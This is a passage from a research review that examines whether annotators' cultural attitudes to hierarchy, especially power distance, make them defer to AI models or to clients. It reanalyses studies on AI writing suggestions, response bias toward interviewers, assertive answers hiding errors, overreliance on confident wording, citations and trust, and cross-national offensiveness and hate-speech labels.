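An earlier conference paper from the same group, *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede's cultural dimensions* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2016), looked at individuals rather than national averages. It examined cultural characteristics and personality traits alongside reported trust in automation, and found that individual differences significantly affected trust in all three countries. Those differences include personality as well as attitudes to hierarchy, so the finding doesn't show that people who accept hierarchy trust machines more. It also concerns reported trust, and someone who reports trusting a machine may still overrule it.

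One large experiment in the same three countries did look at behavior. Participants had to detect targets with the help of automation while the researchers varied its reliability and the workload. These changes had generally consistent effects across the three cultures, which is some reason to expect that annotators anywhere would respond to how often a model is right. People in one country could still have relied on the machine more overall.

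### Do Indian writers accept more AI suggestions?

A more recent experiment recorded what people did with text from a language model. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and paid each $2. Participants wrote four short pieces in English: one each about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. They could press Tab to accept a suggestion, or ignore it.

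On average, Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task and Americans accepted 19%. Text from the AI made up an average of 53% of an Indian's piece and 42% of an American's. Both differences are small by the usual standards. They are also less certain than the reported p-values of under 0.001 imply, because the tests treated each person's four tasks as independent observations. Only 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw any suggestions.

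Even if the difference is real, it has simpler explanations than deference. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people writing in a second language may find AI suggestions more appealing. The suggestions also saved time, which matters to people paid a flat fee. Indian participants took 278 seconds per task without AI and 180 seconds with it.

When Indian participants had their own answer in mind, they usually gave it. The first public figure the AI suggested to them was almost always Western, and none of them wrote about that figure. Sushi might be an exception, since no Indian participant writing without AI named it as a favorite food, but three did when the AI's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three essays are too few to support a conclusion, and people can't be wrong about their favorite food. Labels suggested by an AI would be a closer match to annotation, because an annotator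 who accepts a bad label gives up a correct answer.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians modified suggestions in significantly more tasks than Americans did, 63.5% against 59.4%. The statistics don't support treating this as even mild evidence against deference. The team drew 100 random resamples of each country's tasks and compared the two sets as if they were new data, a method that makes almost any difference significant if the researcher draws enough resamples. The study had only 144 Indian tasks and 116 American ones, and with so few, chance could easily produce a gap of four percentage points.

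Power distance was not part of the experiment. Participants filled in a short version of Shalom Schwartz's values survey, and the two groups differed on eight of its ten values, including power, tradition and conformity. Agarwal and colleagues used the answers only to confirm that the groups were culturally different. A better test of deference would check whether the participants who valued conformity most also accepted the most suggestions.

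### Does a more humanlike chatbot get more trust?

If people defer to AI as they would to a person, they might trust it more when it seems more human. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* with 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Everyone chatted with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday topics. The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a name, wrote informally, varied its response speed and showed warmth and empathy. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

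Participants then played a game with the chatbot for real money. They started with 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The points they sent were tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to give back. People who had talked to the most humanlike version sent almost the same amount as those who had talked to the least humanlike one, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The combined sample from the six countries was large enough to rule out anything but a small effect overall.

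Results differed somewhat between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in a more humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that was humanlike in its design but not in its social behavior. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. With about 100 people per version in each country, they could reliably detect only differences of 0.4 standard deviations or more.

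This is weak evidence against deference to the model, because the changes made the chatbot friendlier but did not significantly change participants' ratings of its intelligence or competence. The game also measured whether people expected the AI to share its points, which has little to do with whether they would correct its facts. A study of confident wording would be more relevant.

In an earlier round of the research, with 1,100 people in ten countries, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot 3.98 out of 5 for being humanlike, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The four lower-rating countries are all rich, so what looks like a cultural difference may be a difference in wealth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared the ratings with each country's cultural distance from the United States and found a correlation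 of 0.52, which was not significant with only ten countries. They did not measure power distance. Previous AI use made no significant difference to the ratings, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the gap.

Unlike all these participants, annotators also know that somebody is paying them to judge the model. This should weaken the model's authority, because a client who was sure the answers were right wouldn't need to ask. The model's authority is likely to be greatest in subjects the annotator can't check, like an unfamiliar branch of law.

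### Pleasing the person who asks

The evidence for deference to the client comes from a better experiment. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics," which Martin Orne defined in 1959, for the cues that let participants guess what a researcher hopes to find. Participants may then try to provide it. Most of the research has used American undergraduates, so the tendency isn't limited to countries with high power distance scores.

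*"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect in Bangalore with 450 men, 250 of them auto rickshaw drivers and 200 of them students at an elite scientific institute. An interviewer played a 21-second music video on two identical phones and told the participant that one phone used her new video player. She asked for his honest opinion about which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. One interviewer was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighborhood. The other was a white foreigner who had been in the city for about a month and needed a translator to talk to the drivers.

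In the first experiment, the two videos were identical, so the right answer was "the same". Fifty men took part in each condition:

| Participants and interviewer | Chose interviewer's video | Chose other video | Said "the same" | Ratio of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
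| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |

Across all four conditions, 103 men chose the interviewer's video and 41 chose the other one, the factor of 2.5 in the paper's abstract. The abstract's factor of 5 holds only for drivers questioned by the foreigner with a translator, and only seven of them chose the other video. If three of the men who chose her video had chosen the other one, the ratio would have been 3.2.

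Dell and colleagues found no significant difference between the drivers' responses to the two interviewers (p = 0.13). But their test excluded drivers who said the videos looked the same, and the two groups differed mostly in how many gave that answer. If those drivers are included, 35 of 50 chose the foreign interviewer's video and 19 of 50 chose the local interviewer's. A simple test of those proportions gives a p-value of about 0.001. The foreign interviewer therefore probably did affect drivers' responses, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

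The fall in "the same" answers, from 22 to 8, matters for human feedback data because discarding ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would not remove labels from people who politely claim to see a difference that isn't there.

In the second experiment, one video was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither phone, 47 of 50 students and 38 of 50 drivers chose the better video. When she said the worse one was hers, 10 of 50 students chose it. Among drivers, 18 of 50 chose it with the local interviewer and 27 of 50 with the foreigner, and this time the difference between interviewers was just significant (p = 0.049). The abstract's statement that people preferred the inferior video is true only of drivers with the foreign interviewer, and even there the margin of 27 to 19 could be chance. But chance can't explain the rise to 27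 from the 4 of 50 drivers who chose the worse video when nobody claimed it.

Dell and colleagues think that participants sincerely believed what they said, because many gave detailed reasons. One student praised the better frame rate of a video that was identical to the other. But a participant who had given an honest opinion asked the interviewer not to be cross if it "wasn't the right one", which points the other way. Whether annotators sincerely believe their answers matters because inviting criticism can only help those who have doubts to report, not those who have come to believe that the client's model is right.

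#### Is it power distance?

Dell and colleagues suspect that social status explains why the drivers and students they interviewed behaved so differently. The drivers earned $5 to $10 a day and usually had some high-school education, while the students were roughly the interviewers' equals. The study did not measure power distance, and India's score can't explain the difference because everyone interviewed was in India.

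Status is a plausible explanation, but the groups differed in other ways. The drivers had less experience with sophisticated technology, and 12 of 50 did not choose the better video even when nobody had claimed either one. People who are less sure of what they see have more reason to agree with someone else. The drivers who met the foreigner also faced two interviewers, because the local one acted as translator. Dell and colleagues say they can't separate this from the effect of the foreigner's status.

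Earlier research suggests that how outsiders affect feedback varies between countries. Patients in Indonesia withheld criticism when government health workers asked how satisfied they were. In a small study in the United States, Indian graduate students gave an Indian interviewer more feedback on a website than they gave an American one. In Kenya, people said they had lied to interviewers they didn't know because they distrusted strangers' motives. East Africa and India both score well above the United States on power distance, so a foreign client couldn't tell from the score alone whether to expect flattery or suspicion.

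Most annotators never meet their client, which should weaken the effect. But a client can reject their work or stop hiring them, while Dell's interviewers had no such power over participants. Participants favored the interviewer's phone even though they had almost nothing to gain from it. Students received only thanks, and many drivers refused a gift worth about $1.

### More flags or fewer

The interviewers in Bangalore made it obvious which answer would please them. In annotation, the answer that pleases the client depends on what the client asks for. If a developer asks people to rate its new assistant, praise may seem polite. If it asks them to find the assistant's mistakes, an annotator who leaves the error box blank may look lazy or incompetent. Someone who wants to please the client would then flag more errors than someone who doesn't care what the client thinks.

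Asking annotators to find errors may work better than asking them to be honest, because it lets them please the client by criticizing the model. This is an inference, since Dell and colleagues never asked anyone to look for faults. They did ask for an honest opinion, and that did not remove the bias, so a general appeal for honesty is probably not enough.

An annotator who defers to the client may flag more answers without flagging them more accurately. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an error. An annotator who defers to nobody flags 14 of the 20, and also 4 correct answers. An annotator who defers to the model flags only the 8 most blatant errors and 1 correct answer. If the client wants errors found, an annotator anxious to satisfy the client flags 15 of the 20, and also 16 correct answers. About half of those 31 flags are wrong, but a client who only counted flags would rate this annotator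 the best of the three.

Obedience can also affect how annotators choose between answers. If an InstructGPT annotator gave the top rank to a useful answer with a small factual error, the ranking alone would not show whether the annotator had missed the error, believed the model, or followed OpenAI's instruction to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness.

Annotators who see the model as an authority might prefer whichever answer sounds more confident. Those who defer to the client would follow the guidelines, so they would choose the more cautious answer if the guidelines penalized overconfidence.

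High power distance could therefore raise the number of flags in one project and lower it in another. A researcher who pooled the two projects might find no relationship between culture and flags, even though each project had one. To separate deference to the model from deference to the client, a researcher could show annotators the same faulty answers but vary whether the answers are attributed to the client's model or a competitor's, and whether the client asks for a general rating or a list of errors. If annotators flag less only when the model is the client's, they are probably trying to please the client. If those who accept hierarchy flag less than equally knowledgeable colleagues regardless of who owns the model, even when the client asks for errors, deference to the model is the more likely explanation.

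## Do annotators miss errors in confident answers, and does culture matter?

In a 2023 experiment, annotators who were native English speakers reported fewer errors in answers that sounded confident. Culture may make this effect stronger or weaker, but there is little evidence either way. In the closest comparison across languages, people relied on confident answers more in Japanese than in German or French, which doesn't match the order of power distance scores for Japan, Germany and France.

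### The assertiveness experiment

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's assertiveness, meaning how confident its wording is, changes how many errors annotators find in it. They had five language models, all far weaker than current ones, summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. They began some prompts with instructions that annotators never saw. In these, they asked the model either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well, or to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't. Two other instructions changed the complexity of the language, and the baseline prompts had none.

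One group of annotators checked the resulting 1,500 answers for seven types of error, including factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting the text in the prompt). A second group rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated its assertiveness and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had changed the tone as intended.

The instructions could also have changed how many mistakes the models made. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. They then excluded answers in which the model refused to respond, because the cautious instruction had raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The appendix gives the share of the remaining answers in which each side found an error:

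| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, annotators | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, annotators | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers counted the most factual errors in assertive answers, where annotators reported the fewest. Annotators reported errors a little more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about one-eleventh as often in assertive ones.

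Ignorance of the subject can't fully explain this, because the pattern was similar for inconsistency, which an annotator can find just by comparing the answer with the text on the screen.

The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the researchers' percentages correspond to only 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The assertive and cautious gaps differ by little more than two standard errors, and the difference between the assertive and baseline gaps could easily be chance. A second analysis makes the overall pattern more convincing. When Hosking and colleagues grouped the answers by how assertive they seemed to annotators, regardless of the hidden instruction, annotators again flagged the more assertive answers less often.

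The researchers were not neutral judges either, because they expected assertive answers to mislead people and could tell from the text which answers were assertive. They acknowledge that their own marks are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings".

#### Why did annotators miss the errors?

Hosking and colleagues think annotators trust assertive answers more. Another possibility is that annotators were in a hurry and used tone as a shortcut. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that covers less than three minutes to read both answers and check each for seven types of error.

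Annotators' general impression of an answer also affected which errors they marked. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed annotators an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though an irrelevant statement can still be true. Annotators might therefore have marked more errors in cautious answers because they disliked them.

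The experiment recorded only whether annotators flagged an error, so it can't show whether they kept quiet out of deference or never noticed the error.

The study by Hosking and colleagues also can't show any effect of culture, because they recruited only native English speakers and did not compare nationalities. The language requirement would probably have excluded many of the Filipino and Bangladeshi annotators who worked on InstructGPT. The study also required a 100% approval rating on earlier tasks, which, like OpenAI's screening, may favor people who are good at giving clients what they want.

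#### Assertiveness and quality ratings

Assertiveness correlated strongly with rated quality, at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. The cautious answers received the lowest ratings. Hosking and colleagues point out that which causes which is unclear, since annotators might prefer assertive answers or might perceive assertiveness in answers that are good for other reasons.

Factual errors had little influence on quality ratings. In the first part of the study, which covered 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues used one group's error flags to predict another group's quality ratings. Refusals lowered the predicted rating most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. A client who collects only overall ratings may therefore learn little about errors, even from annotators who would flag them if asked.

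### Do annotators like confidence or dislike doubt?

Preference data from the same period suggest that annotators dislike doubt more than they like confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets used to train an open reward model for hedges, such as "I think", and strengtheners, such as "it is definitely". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), the opposite of what we would expect if annotators simply liked confidence. In direct comparisons, plain statements with neither did slightly better than strengthened ones, and hedged texts did worst.

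These differences are small, and Zhou and colleagues did not control for whether the answers were correct. A model may hedge more when it knows less, so annotators could reject a hedged answer because it is wrong. One of the four datasets is synthetic, as its title states, so the counts don't come entirely from human choices.

The published figures combine all four datasets, so they don't show whether annotators from different cultures treated hedges differently. One dataset came from OpenAI's project on summaries, which had a sizable Filipino group, and another came from Anthropic's US-based annotators. Comparing these two could in principle reveal a cultural difference, but even separate figures would be hard to interpret because the annotators were judging different kinds of text.

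An answer can seem confident without words that stress certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States trivia questions with the beginning of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that stressed certainty, but looked up the answer about 90% of the time when the reply began with a hedge. Models of that period rarely hedged unless asked to, so most answers that annotators saw would have seemed fairly confident.

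#### Evidence from newer models

The bias against hedges persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one that led a major benchmark at the time. They changed only how each answer began, using either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". This controls for correctness, which Zhou and colleagues' counts did not. All five reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy in ranking it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

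This is only indirect evidence about people, because reward models can learn from AI labels as well as human ones and can exaggerate a weak pattern in their training data. Zhou and colleagues had already tested one of the five models, so only four of the results are new.

Two newer experiments with people suggest that the effect of confidence depends on the task. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators in the United States checked AI-suggested labels. They tended only weakly to under-report the AI's errors, which the paper describes as a way of reducing their workload. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference, but annotators' attitudes to AI did affect their judgments. The weak tendency is a reason not to expect gaps as large as those in the 2023 experiment everywhere. But suggested labels don't have a confident or hesitant tone, so the result is little evidence about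 the effect of assertive prose.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that people agreed with a model more when the display showed its uncertainty about individual words, but were no better at detecting its errors. Marking individual words may make a system look careful, whereas an opening "I'm not sure" makes it look ignorant. If so, clients can't assume that adding signs of doubt will make annotators more critical.

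### Do references make people less critical?

A model can also sound authoritative by citing sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust an answer more when it has references, even meaningless ones. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer. Depending on the group, answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant links, while others saw links taken at random from other people's questions.

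Citations increased trust even when they were random, though random citations increased it less than relevant ones. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Participants checked links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and they trusted those answers less than the ones they didn't check. The tests appear to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which would overstate the certainty of these results.

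Votes by ordinary users show a similar pattern. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes between pairs of answers from models that search the web. For around 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. They added the numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations to the Bradley–Terry formula. The coefficients were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival on either count would win about 57% of the time, other things being equal. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

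These results are correlations, and users may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. The users came from 136 countries, so the data could be useful for studying culture, but the main analysis pools all countries.

Experts seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025) found that researchers comparing answers to scientific questions on its platform preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of those comparisons, made by 102 researchers. An answer one standard deviation ahead in number of citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while having more varied sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset, annotators with PhD-level training also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

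Sources can also help people catch errors. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment by Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. Sources probably help when readers open them but mislead when readers only notice them.

The difference between experts and ordinary users can distort comparisons between countries. If a client's annotators in one country are mostly graduates working in their own field and those in another are not, the second group may be more easily swayed by references for reasons unrelated to their attitudes to authority.

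### The same people in two languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, came closer to testing culture. They recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Everyone answered 30 questions in each of their two languages, so the researchers could compare each person's behavior across the two.

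The task was similar to the one Zhou and colleagues had used. Participants saw a difficult geography question, such as the capital of Malawi, and the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", cut off before the answer. They chose between using the AI's response and looking up the answer themselves later. In each language, 5 of the 30 replies began with strengtheners, 5 with hedges and 15 with something in between, and the other 5 were plain statements.

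When the reply began with a strengthener, participants relied on it 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. The English figure is an average across all three groups.

The results are rather different when the same people are compared across languages. The Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether the reply began with a hedge, a strengthener or something in between. The German speakers relied on strengtheners less in German than in English. The French speakers relied on the AI about equally in both languages, so they probably relied on English strengtheners much less than the 66% average. Their low rate in French therefore seems to come from who was in the group rather than from the French language.

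Language conventions may explain the Japanese result. Earlier linguistic research found that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, while German speakers use more strengtheners. If "I think" is routine in Japanese, listeners learn little from it about how sure the speaker is, so they have less reason to look up the answer. Expressions of certainty may also be more persuasive in Japanese because they are rarer. Neither explanation involves deference. A Japanese participant had the same upbringing during both halves of the experiment, so upbringing alone can't explain the change. It could still play a part if using Japanese leads people to follow Japanese social norms.

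#### Overreliance risk

Relying on a confident answer does no harm if the answer is right. Rathi and colleagues therefore combined people's reliance with the model's accuracy in a measure they call overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = reliance on strengtheners × share of strengthened answers that are wrong

GPT-4o was wrong in 11.3% of the English answers in which it used a strengthener and 14.9% of the Japanese ones. Multiplying these error rates by the reliance rates (66.3% in English and 78.9% in Japanese) gives the risk that a strengthened answer is wrong and a person accepts it. That risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese.

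More than half of this difference comes from the model. If people had relied on Japanese strengtheners only as much as English ones, the risk in Japanese would still have been 9.9%. French had the lowest reliance rate, but its risk of 8.7% was higher than English's because GPT-4o made more mistakes in French.

The measure also combines results from different questions. The reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. People might well be more careful with a medical question than with a geography question. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the error rates are out of date, but the differences in how people read hedges may last longer.

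### Does reliance follow power distance?

If people from more hierarchical societies defer more to a confident model, reliance should rise with the power distance score. The table sets the reliance rates beside Hofstede's scores for the country most closely associated with each language:

| Language | Reliance on strengtheners | Overreliance risk with GPT-4o | Power distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
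| French | 55% | 8.7% | France, 68 |
| Japanese | 79% | 11.7% | Japan, 54 |
| English | 66% | 7.5% | United States, 40 |
| German | 62% | 9.6% | Germany, 35 |

The simple prediction fails for these four languages. France has the highest score but the lowest reliance, and Japan, which has the highest reliance, scores 14 points below France.

This is only weak evidence against a link between power distance and reliance. Four languages are too few for the order to mean much, since even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. There are only three groups of people, because the English results come from the same participants as the others. The American score in the English row is only a placeholder. With three groups, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

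The scores may not apply to the participants either. Rathi and colleagues selected people by language and don't report nationality, so a French speaker could have grown up in Quebec, Belgium or Senegal. All participants described their language skills as advanced, and many may have studied or worked abroad. If John Berry was right that schooling and city life reduce cultural differences in conformity, those differences will be hard to find among bilingual people who take online surveys. The researchers also didn't measure attitudes to hierarchy, so they couldn't test whether the participants most accepting of hierarchy also relied on the model most.

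The results may reflect differences between the samples more than differences between the cultures. Americans in the earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues relied on strengtheners nearly 90% of the time, more than the Japanese speakers did, although the United States has a lower power distance score than Japan. The two experiments used different wording, which may explain some of the gap. But they also had only 25 and 45 people per group, so a few unusually trusting or cautious participants could have noticeably changed the result.

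Power distance scores for the three non-English languages range only from 35 to 68. The experiment included no group chosen to represent higher-scoring countries such as the Philippines and India, so an effect that appears only in very hierarchical societies would not show up in its results.

The task also differs from flagging errors. Participants never saw the AI's answer, so choosing to look up the capital of Malawi didn't mean contradicting it. People who find open disagreement uncomfortable could easily choose to look it up, and then leave an error box blank when a client asks them to mark the same answer as false.

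## Do labels differ between countries, and does power distance explain it?

Labels differ between countries, but usually by much less than they differ between people within a country. In the most direct test so far, power distance was not significantly associated with the labels. However, participants in that test rated how offensive social media comments were, which is quite different from marking a model's factual mistakes. No published study appears to measure annotators' power distance and also count the errors they flag in a model's answers.

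### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. All said they read and wrote English well. Each person rated 40 English comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others relied on their own.

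Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale starting at 0, participants in Arab countries averaged 1.19 and those in Latin America 1.13, compared with 0.80 in both Oceania and East Asia (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). The differences remained when the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and social status. They were smaller among people who had received the definition, but still significant.

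Davani and colleagues then tested whether ratings were associated with Hofstede's six country scores. They found no association with power distance or indulgence (how freely people gratify their desires). Ratings were higher in countries with more uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity) and more individualism. They were also higher in countries that leaned toward femininity rather than masculinity, and toward a short-term rather than a long-term outlook.

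The result for power distance is less conclusive than one would expect from the number of participants, because everyone in a country gets the same score and there were only 21 countries. A simple correlation across 21 countries has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Davani and colleagues don't report how large the association was.

The positive association between individualism and ratings also raises a doubt about the analysis. Participants in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina gave the highest average ratings, yet none of these countries scores especially high on individualism. The association may have appeared only because the researchers entered all six scores into one regression. If they did, an effect of power distance would have been hard to detect, since hierarchical countries tend to be less individualist and the regression can't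 easily separate the two effects.

China alone could also have changed the outcome. It scores high on power distance, but its participants gave by far the lowest ratings, averaging below 0.6. When Davani and colleagues left China out of a different test, on cultural similarity to the United States, a non-significant association became significant. They don't report repeating the power distance test without China. Doing so might have shown that people in hierarchical countries mark more comments as offensive, because Egypt, Brazil and India all score high on power distance.

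Even a clear result in either direction would be weak evidence about error flags. The comments came from strangers on the internet, who have no authority over the reader and no reputation for expertise. People can call a comment offensive without claiming to know better than its writer. Respect for authority might even lead people to mark more comments as offensive, such as those that insult religious leaders or parents.

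### How much of a rating comes from the country?

Differences between individual participants accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the offensiveness ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the comments and from inconsistency in people's ratings.

Country and region together account for 3.6 of the 43.1 points of variation between people, about a twelfth. The square root of a twelfth is 0.29, so even a perfect country score would correlate at only about 0.29 with how readily a person calls comments offensive. The limit could be higher or lower for error flags, because nobody has broken down their variation in this way.

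After rating the comments, participants completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about six moral concerns. One is authority, defined as "deference toward legitimate authorities and the defense of traditions". The authority statements were the study's closest measure of individual deference.

Davani and colleagues tested whether each of the six concerns helped to explain why people in different regions rated comments differently. All six concerns differed between regions, but only care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination) significantly helped to explain the differences in ratings. People in some regions valued authority more, but that did not significantly explain their different ratings.

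For care and purity, the researchers also separated the effect of a person's country from the effect of being unusual within it. They split each score into two parts:

person's score = country's average + person's deviation from that average

Suppose a participant in India scores 4.6 on care and the country average is 4.1, so the participant's deviation is 0.5. A regression can estimate separate effects for the country average and the deviation. For care, each extra point of deviation was associated with a rating 0.14 higher, so this participant's ratings should be about 0.07 higher than those of someone in India with an average care score. The estimate for the country average was 0.27 per point, but it was not significant (p = 0.087). For purity, both estimates were 0.05, and again only the deviation estimate was significant.

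The country estimates were at least as large as the individual ones, but less certain because they were based on 21 countries rather than thousands of people. The results therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one Davani and colleagues draw, which is that individual values matter more than national ones.

The split is still useful for studying deference because it guards against the ecological fallacy. Davani and colleagues don't report it for authority, although they collected the scores needed for it.

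### Hate speech and cultural distance

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from five English-speaking countries: Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five people from each country labeled each of 1,580 posts as hate or non-hate, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of posts.

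Most of the disagreement between countries would have occurred without any cultural differences. Labels from two countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average. When Lee and colleagues instead put people into random groups of five, regardless of nationality, the groups' labels matched on about 81%. Sorting people by country lowered agreement by only about two percentage points on average. The drop was larger for some pairs, such as Singapore and South Africa, whose labels matched on only 74.0% of posts.

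The instructions may have enlarged these differences. Annotators were asked to label from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see each post, so they may have reported what they thought was typical of their country rather than their own view.

Countries agreed less when they were further apart on an index of cultural distance that draws on Hofstede's scores (a correlation of −0.66 across ten pairs of countries). Because the index combines several dimensions, the result can't be attributed to power distance alone. The correlation also depends heavily on Singapore, which appears in the four most distant pairs. Those pairs have distances from 2.2 to 3.8, while the other six are all below 0.5.

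Singapore was unusual in ways unrelated to Hofstede's dimensions. Lee and colleagues recruited its annotators through a separate platform, and those annotators agreed with one another slightly less than annotators in any other country. Singapore's labels also agreed least with those from South Africa, the closest of the other four countries to Singapore on the power distance index.

### Admitting to not understanding

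Participants in the 21-country study could also answer "I do not understand this message" instead of giving a rating. How often they did so is a closer measure of deference than the ratings are, because some people may find it embarrassing to admit confusion to the person paying them. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this answer about 6% of the time. The figure was 4% in the India and Singapore region, 3% in the Arab countries and Latin America, and 2% in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

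Surprisingly, participants in the regions with most of the native English speakers reported the most trouble with English comments. The regions with lower rates also tend to score higher on power distance, so participants there may have guessed rather than admit confusion. But fluent readers may also be better at noticing that a comment makes no sense without its context. Davani and colleagues suggest that the use of English comments may explain the regional differences. Women also reported trouble more often than men, 5% of the time compared with 3%.

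The hate speech study gives a reason to doubt that culture is the main cause. Its American annotators chose "I don't know" for only 2.7% of labels, compared with 5.8% to 6.8% in the other four countries. Power distance can't easily explain this, since the United States scores fairly low on it. Lee and colleagues suggest the American rate was lower because they recruited those annotators from the most experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The instructions also warned that repeatedly answering "I don't know" could get a submission rejected, which gives workers who depend on a good record a strong reason to hide their doubts, whatever their culture.

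Davani and colleagues removed the "I do not understand" answers before their other analyses. This is reasonable when people are candid, but if some guessed rather than admit confusion, their guesses remain in the data as ordinary ratings.

### Cultural zones in eight datasets

Saakyan and colleagues looked for patterns across safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. Only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified. The eight include the two studies of offensive and hateful comments above, and the others cover chatbot conversations, AI-generated images and harmful online content.

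The researchers grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which is more up to date than Hofstede's scores. Two main axes account for over 70% of the variation in survey answers between countries. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

For ratings on a scale, the model was:

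H_ij = β₀ + β_C · C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

- **H_ij** is the rating that person *i* gave to item *j*.
- **β₀** is the baseline rating.
- **C_i** records the person's cultural zone, and **β_C** holds the amount by which each zone's ratings differ from the baseline.
- **u_i** is how much more harshly or mildly this person rates than others in the same zone.
- **v_j** is how harmful people in general find the item.
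- **ε_ij** is whatever remains unexplained.

Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model with and without the zones. If the zones explain part of why some people rate more harshly than others, adding them shrinks the variance of u_i. A fall from 1.00 to 0.95, for example, would mean that the zones explained 5% of the variance between raters.

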